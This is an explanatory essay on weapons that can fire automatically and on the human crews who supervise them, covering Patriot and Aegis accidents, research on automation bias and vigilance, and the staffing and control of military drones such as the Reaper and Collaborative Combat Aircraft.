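Weapons that can detect a target and fire at it without a human command have been in service for more than 40 years. Navies and armies built them to stop missiles that arrive too fast for a person to aim at, and most of these weapons still have crews. They are therefore the longest-running test of whether human supervision lasts once a machine can operate without it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists Phalanx, Aegis, Patriot and munitions like the Harpy as weapons that can, under defined conditions, select and attack targets without a person triggering each shot.

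### Weapons with an automatic setting

Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that the US Navy has mounted on ships since 1980 as a last defence against missiles. In manual mode, the gun tracks a missile but fires only if someone presses a button. In automatic mode, it fires unless someone presses "hold fire". A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers the last 1.5 km, roughly the gun's effective range, in five seconds, which gives an operator time to press a button but hardly enough to decide whether to press it. Phalanx guns also protected bases in Iraq, where they had made more than 100 intercepts by 2010, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

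Things have gone wrong with the Phalanx both on standby and in automatic mode. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles and killed 37 sailors while the ship's Phalanx was on standby. In February 1991 a Phalanx in automatic mode on USS Jarrett fired at a cloud of metal strips that the battleship USS Missouri had released as a decoy, and a few rounds hit the Missouri.

Aegis links a warship's radar, computers and missiles. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* describes the modes in which Aegis can operate. In the most manual mode, sailors examine each radar track and label it friendly, unknown or hostile. The Navy can automate the labelling with rules it calls doctrines. Under the "Auto SM" doctrine, the computer picks out threatening targets and the crew fires. Under "Auto-Special", the computer fires at anything that meets set parameters, and the crew can only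 halt the engagement.

The time available to an Aegis crew depends on how far away the missile is when it comes over the horizon. For a radar and a missile at heights *h*₁ and *h*₂ in metres, the distance in kilometres is roughly

distance = 4.1 × (√*h*₁ + √*h*₂)

A radar 15 metres above the water can detect a missile flying at 5 metres from about 25 km away. At 300 metres a second, the missile arrives in just under a minute and a half. At three times that speed it takes less than half a minute, and the ship needs part of that time to track the missile and get an interceptor to it.

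Patriot is the US Army's ground-based equivalent, in service since 1984. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist, worked on it for more than 35 years. He explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that Patriot cannot fire in semi-automatic mode until an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The operator can also abort a missile in flight. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, Patriot's manufacturer, Raytheon, has described this arrangement as "man-in-the-loop" override, although someone who can only override a weapon is on the loop.

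An engineer told Hawley that Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an early-1970s system for fighting the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot works at much lower altitudes, where friendly jets and airliners also fly. The Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. They first used it in combat in 1991, against Iraqi Scud ballistic missiles, because those engagements were too complex and too quick for a person to control directly. CSET found that by 2002, Army guidance had made automatic engagement the default.

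Active protection systems for tanks leave the crew no time to veto individual shots. The Soviet Drozd of the early 1980s and the Israeli Trophy, which made its first combat interception in 2011, use radar to detect an incoming rocket and fire at it just before it hits. A rocket launched from 100 metres away at 300 metres a second arrives in a third of a second. The crew can switch the system off beforehand, for example when soldiers are walking beside the tank.

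An operator normally approves each launch of Israel's Iron Dome, which intercepts rockets and shells. Its computer predicts where each rocket will land and disregards those heading for open ground. It then alerts the operator, who must decide almost instantly whether to fire, according to Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012). This puts the operator in the loop, whereas the crew of a Phalanx in automatic mode is only on the loop. But the Iron Dome operator may have no better chance than the Phalanx crew of spotting a mistake, because the computer has already selected which rockets to flag and there is little time to check.

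| Weapon | Use of the automatic mode | What the crew can do | Rough time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx | Missiles that have got past other defences | Hold fire | About 5 seconds |
| Aegis | Missile attacks too fast or numerous for manual control | Halt the engagement | Under 90 seconds for a slow sea-skimming missile, under 30 for a fast one |
| Patriot | Mainly ballistic missiles | Halt the launch or abort the missile in flight | About a minute in one case from 2003 |
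| Trophy, Drozd | Whenever the crew has switched it on | Switch it off beforehand | A fraction of a second |
| Iron Dome | An operator normally approves launches | Refuse to fire | From under 15 seconds near Gaza to about 90 around Tel Aviv |
| Harpy | From launch onwards | Nothing after launch | None |

The times for Phalanx, Aegis and tank protection come from the simple calculations above, because armed forces don't publish exact figures. The Iron Dome times are how long residents have to reach shelter.

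### The Harpy

The Harpy is the early exception to the rule that a person stays near the weapon. Israel Aircraft Industries developed it in the late 1980s to destroy air-defence radars. A ground crew launches it from a truck, and it circles over an area until it picks up a radar signal of a type stored in its memory, then dives at the source. The crew chooses the area and the kinds of radar to attack, but cannot see what the Harpy has found or call it back.

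The Harpy therefore gave target selection to a machine about three decades before anyone used the V2U in Ukraine. Its task is far easier than the V2U's, because a working radar emits a signal that distinguishes it from objects such as tractors. But recognising the radar correctly doesn't make the attack safe or lawful, because the radar may stand next to a hospital, which a Harpy cannot detect.

The same company later built the Harop, which has a camera and a data link so that an operator can choose the target and abort the attack. This gave a person back a job that a machine was already doing. A wish for supervision was probably only part of the reason, because the camera also lets the Harop attack things that emit no signal, and the company kept developing the Harpy too.

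### Why armed forces accepted automatic fire

Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries with defensive weapons that could fire automatically under human supervision. Few people objected, although many object to drones that choose their own targets. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in 2014 that most participants in the debate found autonomy more acceptable for defending a base or a ship. It also reported that US policy explicitly approved autonomy against attacks too fast or too large for people to handle.

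Speed is the main reason these weapons are allowed to fire without human approval. If nobody fires at an incoming missile within seconds, people die, as they did on the USS Stark, so waiting for approval is dangerous. Missiles are also easier to tell apart from innocent objects than most targets are. Friendly aircraft, for example, don't normally follow the path of a ballistic missile. A warship can also warn other ships and aircraft to keep away, which leaves fewer things to hit by mistake. If the gun does fire at the wrong thing, it may well hit a decoy or a piece of debris.

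When these conditions weaken, commanders bring people back into the decision. Defense.info's *Army ADA Faces the Future* reports that US air-defence units may respond rapidly to ballistic missiles, but that different rules apply to aircraft and cruise missiles, which are slower. A Patriot battery can face both kinds of threat on the same day, and its automatic mode works against both, so the difference comes from the Army's rules.

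Air defence still has crews, although someone who saw these weapons in the mid-1980s could reasonably have predicted that the crews would soon disappear. Technical ability alone clearly wasn't enough to remove them. Tank protection is a counterexample, since it has long been routine for nobody to supervise its individual shots. In the other cases, the crew now mostly decides when to switch the automatic mode on and when to stop it. How much control that leaves them is harder to establish, and the best evidence comes from accidents.

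### Two allied aircraft in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen. The first was a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait late on 22 March. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) reports that as the Tornado began its descent, a Patriot battery's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The battery sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The battery's crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, and their missile killed the pilot and navigator instantly.

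A person authorised that launch with very little information. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery crew reached headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and couldn't see the wider air picture. They also lacked the codes for one of the two signals that could have identified the Tornado. The computer's definition of an anti-radiation missile was very broad because it covered types from all over the world, and a descending Tornado matched it. British investigators concluded that the aircraft's own identification equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that the aircrew could not see.

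The investigators also blamed firing doctrine and training that had taught crews to shoot early and trust the computer. If the crew had waited briefly, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado when its flight path changed. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command emphasised the aircraft's faulty transponder and found that the crew had followed procedures and the rules of engagement when they fired. The two inquiries are compatible, but if the crew followed every rule and still shot down a friendly aircraft, human approval added almost no protection beyond the rules.

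Commanders then told batteries to keep their launchers on standby, so that Patriot could stay in automatic mode but not fire until someone had taken a second look. On 2 April, radio interference made a nonexistent ballistic missile appear on the radar. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers made ready, meaning only that crews should prepare. According to Hawley, the officer did not know, or had forgotten, that the batteries were still in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. When the missile turned on its seeker to look for the ballistic missile, it detected a US Navy F/A-18 instead and hit it, killing the pilot.

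An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer, who could have aborted the missile after launch. Hawley calls this hindsight and thinks the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. In any case, the officer does not seem to have been an effective supervisor, because the order given after the second look caused the kind of mistaken launch that the second look was supposed to prevent.

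The Defense Science Board (2005) called Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. It found that Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, with eight successes and one probable success. The Board also noted a third incident, in which an American pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it.

The two mistaken launches made up 18 percent of Patriot's engagements, a rate the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. They were much rarer relative to the 41,000 sorties that coalition aircraft flew. The Board estimated that some 60 Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times in total. In two million observations, an error rate of one in a million would be enough to produce two false targets. A drone looking for ten vehicles among a thousand other objects faces the same problem, but the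 ratio of friends to enemies was far higher for Patriot.

The Board described Patriot's operating protocol as "largely automatic" and suited to heavy missile attacks, which Iraq was not launching. Crews had also become less able to take over. An Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) said that controllers had trained mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills they needed to track aircraft.

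### The Vincennes

The crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes made the opposite mistake from the Patriot crews, who trusted their equipment too much. On 3 July 1988, while fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, the ship shot down Iran Air flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The Aegis system had correctly recorded a climbing aircraft with a civilian identification code, but the crew reported a descending military one. The captain ordered the launch about seven minutes after the airliner took off.

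CSET contrasts the Navy's approach with the Army's. The Navy assigned several sailors to identify each aircraft and warned them in training that the equipment could fail, yet a Navy crew also shot down an innocent aircraft. The sailors were under extreme stress. Intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and the USS Stark had been hit a year earlier.

The Vincennes crew don't seem to have taken in the computer's correct information, so the case is not a good example of people rejecting a computer's advice, though it is sometimes cited as one. Aegis also made the mistake easier by displaying the airliner's altitude as a number without showing whether it was rising or falling, so a stressed sailor had to compare readings over time. Ding (2024) argues that procurement officials' and contractors' choices about how to develop software were central to both the Vincennes and the Patriot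 accidents, without denying that the crews made errors too. The Vincennes accident was still mainly a human error, since the system largely worked and all the data needed to save the airliner was on board.

Such errors have continued. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air-defence systems, examines the Vincennes alongside later shoot-downs of airliners over Ukraine in 2014 and near Tehran in 2020. An Iranian commander said the operator in the Tehran case had ten seconds to decide. In December 2024 the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea, and both aviators ejected safely. These cases make it hard to argue that a person in the loop is always a safeguard. A computer applying a rule never to fire on a climbing aircraft with a civilian code would have spared the airliner that the Vincennes shot down.

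### Why watching is hard

In 2004 the general in charge of the Army's air-defence centre asked Hawley's laboratory how crews could be alert at the right moment. The general described their work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

Psychologists had been studying this problem since the Second World War, when the British wanted to know why radar operators missed submarines. Norman Mackworth (1948) had volunteers watch a pointer that moved one small step round a blank dial each second. Twelve times in each half-hour, it jumped twice as far, and the volunteers had to press a key. They missed about 15 percent of the jumps in the first half-hour and more than 25 percent in each of the next three. A half-hour break, or a telephone call halfway through asking them to do better, restored their performance for a while. Their eyesight had not changed, so the decline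 was mostly in attention.

Mackworth's jumps came every two or three minutes, far more often than a Patriot crew sees a false missile. People miss more targets when targets are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures resembling airport X-rays. People missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did.

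Lisa Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" (1983) explains why engineers keep giving people the job of watching automated systems. Designers automate what they can because they consider the operator unreliable, then leave the operator whatever they could not automate, which tends to be the hardest part. Operators who rarely do the work by hand lose the skill to take over, and they get less practice the better the system works, so the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training. Bainbridge also argued that because engineers bring in a computer to apply rules faster or more accurately than a person can, the person cannot verify each decision in real time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

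Bainbridge was writing mainly about factories and power plants, but her account fits Patriot closely. Hawley gave similar warnings about Patriot in 1992, and a senior officer on the Army's investigation told him his paper had "predicted everything that happened". But after 1991 the Army had cut crews' training and experience. Hawley concluded that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated. Officials could say such a system was under "positive human control", as policy required, even if that meant little more than "a warm body" at the console. Breaking Defense quotes the phrase "the illusion of human judgment" as a description of such arrangements.

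### Experiments on following bad advice

An alert supervisor can still defer to the machine, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. It leads to errors of omission, in which people miss something because the computer did not flag it, and errors of commission, in which they follow a wrong instruction. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave students a simulated flying task, with or without a computer that was usually right. When the computer failed to flag an event, students using it missed the event 41 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for those working without one. When it gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65 percent of the time, even though other instruments showed it was wrong.

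A review by Lyell and Coiera (2016) found that people made more errors from trusting automation too much when it was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. A more reliable weapon can still be safer overall, even though its crew contributes less. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a weapon picks 100 wrong targets in 10,000 and its crew stops 60, leaving 40 mistakes. An improved version picks only 10 wrong targets, and its more trusting crew stops 2, leaving 8. A count of supervised weapons would not show the crew's smaller contribution, because both versions are supervised.

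*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment in a military setting, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia, China and Japan. Participants had 10 or 7 seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether the adviser had finished "extensive testing and training" or was still undergoing it.

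People changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. Random advice would agree with them about half the time, so they must have switched in nearly half of the disagreements, assuming that hardly anyone abandoned an answer the adviser shared. People with a moderate amount of knowledge and experience of AI relied on it most. Their estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 25 percent, compared with 20 percent for those with the least and 16 percent for those with the most. Participants who had done well during practice also switched less often.

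The study is better evidence of reliance than of error, because changing one's answer is a mistake only if the advice is wrong. The average participant got 2.65 out of 5 practice rounds right without any time pressure, barely better than chance, and someone who is guessing loses nothing by listening to an adviser. Patriot operators know much more about their task, so the results don't apply directly to them.

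In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026, *What is Human in Judgment?*) gave the same task to 236 West Point cadets, who are closer to the people who will do the job. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the AI's advice themselves, the cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 percent of rounds and the civilians in 9.0 percent. These figures seem to include rounds in which the advice was correct. Counting only rounds with wrong advice, and adjusting for differences such as practice scores, the researchers estimated the rates at 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians.

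The cadets also paid more attention to how well tested an adviser was, switching almost twice as often for a fully tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the civilians treated the two nearly alike. The cadets were no better, however, at accepting correct advice. Both groups reportedly rejected it in about 45 percent of rounds, but this figure is doubtful because the number of rounds analysed is about what one would expect if it included all the easy rounds with AI advice, even those in which the AI agreed with the participant. If so, many of the people counted as rejecting correct advice had kept an answer that was already right.

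### Can better training and slower rules restore control?

The West Point results support the most common reply to the Patriot accidents, that the Army trained its crews badly and can train them better. Cadets learn about AI and about making decisions in combat, and they made fewer than half as many errors as the civilians. But the researchers say they cannot prove that training was the reason. West Point selects its students, fewer than half of those invited took part, and the civilians had taken the test three years earlier, before most people had used a chatbot. The typical cadet also finished the survey in 12 minutes, well before the performance of Mackworth's volunteers began to decline, so the experiment tested judgment and not vigilance. It also didn't test for errors of omission.

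Evidence from experienced operators is less encouraging. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites a 1998 study in which experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission than inexperienced ones. A review by Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners and that training or instructions cannot prevent it. The cadets' results suggest that the conclusion about training is too strong, since training may reduce the bias without eliminating it.

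The Army changed its training after 2003. Hawley reports that Patriot crews began to practise situations like those in Iraq and to question the computer's classifications. But the courses did not become much longer, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before becoming truly proficient. During tests of new software, crews kept making the same kind of mistakes, especially when events did not follow the script. This is stronger evidence than a survey because it involves real crews and real equipment. Hawley's account ends in 2017, and the Army may have improved since.

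The trust that crews build through practice can also go out of date. Hawley wants crews to learn from experience when they can rely on a system and when they need to check it. Ilachinski (2017), in *AI, Robots, and Swarms*, points out that a weapon able to learn would need periodic retesting, because passing a test doesn't establish how it will behave after it changes. Its crew would presumably need retraining too.

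Better displays should help in principle. The Defense Science Board asked for new Patriot software and screens that would give operators more control. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that the most effective designs encourage people to check the computer's output independently. Simplistic or hard-to-follow explanations can increase misplaced trust. But independent checking needs a second source of information. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had only one screen and a radio, and no change to the screen's layout would have shown them what other units knew.

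Airports counter boredom more directly, by having X-ray machines insert images of weapons into pictures of real bags. This keeps screeners alert and measures how many of the weapons they miss. An air-defence unit could do the same with false tracks, but it would have to make sure nobody fired a real missile at one.

Rules that slow down firing have the clearest effect. After the F/A-18 shoot-down, the Air Force took away Patriot crews' authority to fire without its permission, even in self-defence. Crews launched no more Patriots in that war, so no more friendly aircraft were lost to them. Hawley notes that this effectively took Patriot out of the fight, because ballistic missiles often arrive before anyone can get permission, and that it was lucky Iraq fired no more of them. The Air Force still held that authority in 2017.

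The rule worked because crews usually have time to get a second opinion about an aircraft. Even another minute might have saved the Tornado. In an attack by dozens of ballistic missiles, the same delay would let some of them through. Hawley has doubts about automation, but he thinks crews should let the automatic mode run in that case.

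## The crews behind large unmanned aircraft

Patriot and Phalanx crews watch weapons that could fire without them, but large military drones came into use long before software could do a pilot's job, so people kept flying them from the ground. The best-documented examples are the US Air Force's MQ-1 Predator, retired in 2018, and the larger MQ-9 Reaper. Both can watch an area for hours and fire missiles.

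### Who flies a Reaper

A launch crew near the runway controls the Reaper's takeoff over a direct radio link. A satellite signal arrives a second or two late, which makes landing by hand dangerous. After takeoff, the launch crew hands the aircraft over to a pilot and a sensor operator, who may be in Nevada while the aircraft is over Asia. The pilot steers and fires the weapons. The sensor operator aims the camera and keeps a laser on the target for the missile to follow. A commander, or a controller working with troops on the ground, must first approve the attack.

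A mission intelligence coordinator joins them. The US Air Force created this job because the crew could not keep up with the information coming in from other sources. Analysts at other bases study the video, and maintainers look after the aircraft and the satellite equipment. In 2009 contractors did three-quarters of the flight-line maintenance on the main Predator and Reaper force, and all the flight-line maintenance for special operations.

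Crews can now also take off and land Reapers automatically over the satellite link. The launch crew no longer has to fly the aircraft, but somebody still has to refuel and arm it.

### 168 people for one patrol

The Air Force counts its drone operations in patrols, each of which keeps one aircraft over an area around the clock. In 2011 it told the Los Angeles Times that keeping a Predator in the air for 24 hours took at least 168 people, and that the larger Global Hawk, a high-altitude surveillance drone, took 300. General Philip Breedlove, then the vice chief of staff, said that finding people for unmanned aircraft was the Air Force's biggest staffing problem.

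Shift work explains part of the total. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one seat filled around the clock takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, not counting cover for leave, illness or training. In 2014 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the Air Force considered ten pilots per patrol the best number. An equal number of sensor operators brings the total to about 20 people. Most of the others repaired the aircraft, ran the communications or analysed what the cameras recorded.

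The Air Force also said that an F-16 fighter needed fewer than 100 people per mission, which is fewer than the Predator needed. But an F-16 mission usually lasts a few hours, so a full day of cover would take several missions, and a crewed aircraft that filmed all day would need analysts too. In 2021 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that a Global Hawk cost about 17 percent less per flying hour over its lifetime than the P-8, a crewed patrol aircraft.

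Unmanned aircraft did not reduce the number of people the Air Force needed, because the Air Force used them to do much more surveillance. This is consistent with Bradshaw and colleagues' point about efficiency gains. In 2009 the Air Force was about 100 pilots short and needed to grow to more than 1,100 crews within three to five years. It also could not train linguists and imagery analysts fast enough. Air Force planners complained that most video "falls on the floor" after its first live use, meaning that no one studies it fully. In 2015 the Pentagon cut the number of daily patrols from 65 to 60 because crews were overworked.

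### One pilot for several aircraft

The Air Force planned to save labour through multi-aircraft control. A drone may fly for hours to its patrol area with little for the pilot to do, so one pilot could watch several drones while their autopilots flew them. In its 2009 plan, the Air Force expected this and related changes in training and organisation to cut the number of operators needed for transit flights by up to 40 percent. Multi-aircraft control might also free some crews from quiet missions for a surge.

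The same planners wanted far more crews, since they expected the number of patrols to grow faster than each patrol's need for operators would shrink. The saving was also small compared with the whole workforce. Suppose that a quarter of flying time is transit. Then the saving per patrol is

operators saved = 20 × 0.25 × 0.4 = 2

This would reduce the total workforce from 168 people to 166. Even if one pilot could handle four aircraft throughout their missions, which would cut the operator-to-vehicle ratio for pilots by three-quarters, the number of pilots per patrol would fall from 10 to 2.5 and the total workforce by less than 5 percent.

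The control stations were supposed to make multi-aircraft control routine by September 2010, but they did not. In February 2014 the U.S. Air Force replaced its 2009 plan with *RPA Vector* (2014), which aimed to balance its ambitions against "the reality of constrained resources". The new plan still listed multi-aircraft control among the technologies to improve, and transit flights among its uses.

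In 2016 Colonel Brandon Baker, who directed the service's work on remotely piloted aircraft, said that people were still physically flying Predators and Reapers from ground stations and that this "can't happen in the future". According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, he wanted to move the pilot from in the loop to on the loop, in charge of a fleet of small drones that largely flew themselves. He was forecasting an end to human steering, but a human would still decide on airstrikes.

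By early 2024, Air Force special operations crews had demonstrated that one crew could control three Reapers. In July 2026, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit asked companies to propose a cheaper successor to the Reaper. Its request, *Massed Modular Aircraft*, still listed control of many aircraft by one operator as a desired feature, but put it among the "secondary attributes", below range, payload and low cost.

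The feature works in demonstrations, and one likely reason for the seventeen-year delay is that a quiet flight can become busy. If two of a pilot's four aircraft develop faults, or one of the four detects something urgent, the pilot needs help at once. A prudent commander therefore keeps spare crews on duty, which uses up much of an already small saving.

### Collaborative Combat Aircraft

The Air Force has gone further with a new type of drone than it did with the Reaper. Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCAs) are jet-powered drones that accompany crewed fighters and carry missiles or sensors for them. On 17 June 2026 the service ordered two models into production, General Atomics' FQ-42 and Anduril's FQ-44. It plans to buy more than 150 by the end of the decade and eventually about 1,000, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*.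 By September the plan had grown to at least 500 by 2032, according to Trevithick (2026), *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*.

In late 2026 both models were still in testing. An FQ-44 prototype first fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile in July, according to The Aviationist's *YFQ-44A CCA Fires AIM-120 AMRAAM for the First Time* (2026). *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay* (Singsit, 2026) reported the FQ-42's launch of the same missile on 2 December. An FQ-42 prototype had crashed shortly after take-off in April. General Atomics paused flights for about six weeks and resumed them with a software fix, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*.

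No one flies a CCA with a stick. Air Force officers described the two parts of its software at a February panel, transcribed in the Air & Space Forces Association's *Integrating CCAs into the Operational Force* (2026). "Flight autonomy" keeps the aircraft flying safely. "Mission autonomy" does what a pilot would do in a fight, such as choosing how to carry out a manoeuvre. The Air Force buys the mission software separately so that it can replace it. In one test flight, an aircraft switched from one company's mission software to another's without landing.

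On the ground, a rugged laptop is enough to load the mission plan and start an automatic taxi and take-off, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Anduril’s YFQ-44A Completes First Experimental Testing with Air Force Operators*. In the air, a fighter pilot gives orders on a tablet. An F-22 pilot has already tried this with a stand-in aircraft.

Weapons are the exception. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* states that the decision to release any weapon "remains exclusively with a human operator". General Dale White, who manages the programme, added that the aircraft can carry out the firing sequence by itself within limits the pilot sets. The announcement does not specify whether the pilot must pick the target or may approve one that the software proposes.

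The rule reflects policy as well as technical limits. In January 2025 Major General Joseph Kunkel, then in charge of planning the future force, said that fully autonomous drones would "not be compliant with the American way of war", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Now CCAs Can Do Things ‘We Didn’t Think Were Possible’*. Kunkel also said that an enemy is less likely to cut the link by jamming if the person giving orders is in an aircraft next to the drone. That helps only while the fighter stays close, and it exposes the supervisor to danger that the Predator had avoided.

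### How many drones can one pilot direct?

The exact number of CCAs per fighter is classified. Since 2022 officials had suggested between two and five, with two the most likely. Kunkel said in 2025 that tests and simulations supported more than expected, and that "simple algorithms" had cut pilots' workload enough without very advanced AI. The head of Lockheed Martin said that a pilot of its F-35 could already control eight. Air Force and industry leaders said a pilot could control up to six "with relative ease", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New CCA Unit at Beale Won’t Be ‘Schoolhouse’*.

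Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, who commands the unit that works out how to use the drones, was more cautious. He told the Air & Space Forces Association panel in February 2026 that the mental burden of managing them while leading a formation was "quite high", though it should fall as the software improves. His view deserves more weight than Lockheed's because his unit has to make the arrangement work and has nothing to sell. Directing eight drones in a demonstration also doesn't show that a pilot could do it under attack.

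Jensen expects control of each CCA to pass from person to person during a flight, with potentially dozens of people dealing with the same aircraft. That makes "drones per pilot" a poor measure of how many people the system needs. In an exercise at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, reported in August, Air Force staff gave an FQ-44 prototype its tasks from several places instead of one control centre. According to Air Data News, Anduril said the arrangement was meant to reduce staffing.

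The quality of supervision may change too. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who runs the purchasing programme, told the panel that pilots who tried the controls at first wanted to see and direct every detail. After watching the software perform hundreds of times in simulation, they asked for less information and gave broader orders. Helfrich took this as a sign of healthy trust, and it may be. But Patriot crews also learned to trust a computer that usually worked, and a pilot who has removed most of the information from the screen is less likely to notice when the software makes a mistake.

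### The Navy's tanker and Australia's Ghost Bat

The US Navy's MQ-25 Stingray is a carrier-based drone built to refuel fighters. It carries no weapons, so nobody has to approve an attack. Its software flies the aircraft, while an operator aboard the ship gives commands with a keyboard and mouse. On deck, a sailor directs it with a handheld controller. The Navy first planned to have it in service in 2024, but no carrier had deployed with one by late 2026.

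The MQ-25 is a new aircraft that largely flies itself, yet in 2020 the Navy created a career for its operators, with the rank of warrant officer, and said it would train about 450 of them over six to ten years. The Navy planned to buy 76 aircraft, or about one for every six operators, though some operators would be teaching or working ashore at any time. It evidently did not expect automatic flight to eliminate the operator's job soon.

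Australia's counterpart to the CCA is the MQ-28 Ghost Bat, which Boeing developed with the Royal Australian Air Force. TWZ pointed out that the Ghost Bat's live firing came before the American one, by seven months. In December 2025, a Ghost Bat shot down a target drone with an AIM-120, whereas the American missile was fired at a simulated target. An operator in an E-7A, a crewed radar aircraft, supervised the Ghost Bat and authorised the shot. In an earlier test, one E-7A operator had directed two real Ghost Bats and a simulated one. The US Air Force took an F-15EX fighter to Japan in July 2026 to practise working with the Ghost Bat.

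| Aircraft | Who or what flies it | Who authorises weapons | Aircraft per person | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaper | A remote pilot, with some automatic take-offs and landings | The pilot fires after a commander or ground controller gives clearance | One; three in a demonstration | In service |
| FQ-42, FQ-44 | Software, on orders from a pilot or ground operator | A human operator | Two in early plans; six to eight claimed | In production and testing |
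| MQ-25 | Software, on an operator's commands | Nobody: unarmed | Six trained operators planned per aircraft | In testing |
| MQ-28 | Software, on orders from a crewed aircraft | A person in another aircraft | Two, plus one simulated, in a test | In testing |

American and Australian officers have both handed the steering to software and kept a person to decide whether to shoot. Their agreement is weak evidence that this division of labour is natural or permanent, because the two air forces work closely together and Boeing builds aircraft for both.

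### What removing the cockpit saves

An aircraft without a cockpit can be smaller and lighter, though Lieutenant General Hoffman expected secure communications to cancel out the saving. In 2005 an Air Force colleague, Bobby Smart, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that each Global Hawk cost $40 million to $50 million, plus $10 million for its sensors, and that the people who ran it and analysed its data added a great deal to the cost over its life.

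Figures in the US Air Force's 2009 plan allow a rough check on which of these costs mattered more. Planners assumed that a patrol would need 16 megahertz of satellite capacity and that commercial satellites charged about $40,000 per megahertz a year, so

satellite rent per patrol = 16 × $40,000 = $640,000 a year

At an average of $100,000 each, an invented round number, the 168 people would cost $16.8 million a year, or 26 times the rent. The rent excludes ground stations, encryption and the military's own satellites. Even so, a better radio link could not have made a Predator patrol cheap. Large savings had to come from the people who repaired the aircraft and watched the video, and multi-aircraft control affected neither group.

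Newer autonomy could reduce some of this staffing. Pilots must fly regularly to keep their skills, which wears out aircraft and creates maintenance work. Software doesn't need the practice, so the U.S. Air Force intends to keep its Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCAs) ready but fly them as little as possible. A spokesperson told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a CCA unit would need "an order of magnitude" fewer people than a traditional fighter or drone unit.

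That is a projection for a unit that keeps most of its aircraft parked, while Reapers have flown patrols every day for years. In a long war, CCAs would also need people to refuel, arm and repair them each day, possibly at several small airfields. The comparison also leaves out the fighter pilots who direct CCAs. Part of the promised saving comes from flying less, and nobody can measure the rest until an operational unit flies at a wartime pace. According to Air Data News, the number of people needed to keep large numbers of CCAs fighting was the question still under study in the Creech exercise.

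The aircraft themselves have become cheaper. Helfrich said in June that a CCA would cost at most about a third as much as an F-35, or less than roughly $30 million, and by September the target was $20 million, according to Breaking Defense. The Air Force no longer follows Hoffman's advice to put a person in any aircraft big enough to hold one. But a CCA costs less partly because it does less and relies on a crewed fighter to direct it, so the price difference is not just the cost of a cockpit.

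Combat losses have made the need for cheaper aircraft more urgent. General Atomics stopped making Reapers for the Air Force in 2025, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force to begin concept refinement of MQ-9 replacement* (2026). By 13 August 2026, the United States had lost 45 Reapers, about a quarter of its fleet, in the war against Iran. Each had cost $30 million to $50 million. The Air Force now wants at least 180 successors at about $10 million each before sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force moves to accelerate effort to replace MQ-9 Reaper*, though Trevithick gives a goal of 500.

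Cheaper aircraft would make staff a larger share of the total cost. A round-the-clock patrol uses about four aircraft. Four Reapers at $30 million each cost $120 million, and 168 people would cost $168 million over ten years at the invented wage, or 58 percent of the total. With four aircraft at $10 million each, the staff share would rise to 81 percent, although the cost of sensors for the new aircraft would lower it somewhat. The Air Force would have a stronger financial reason to reduce staff than it had in 2009.

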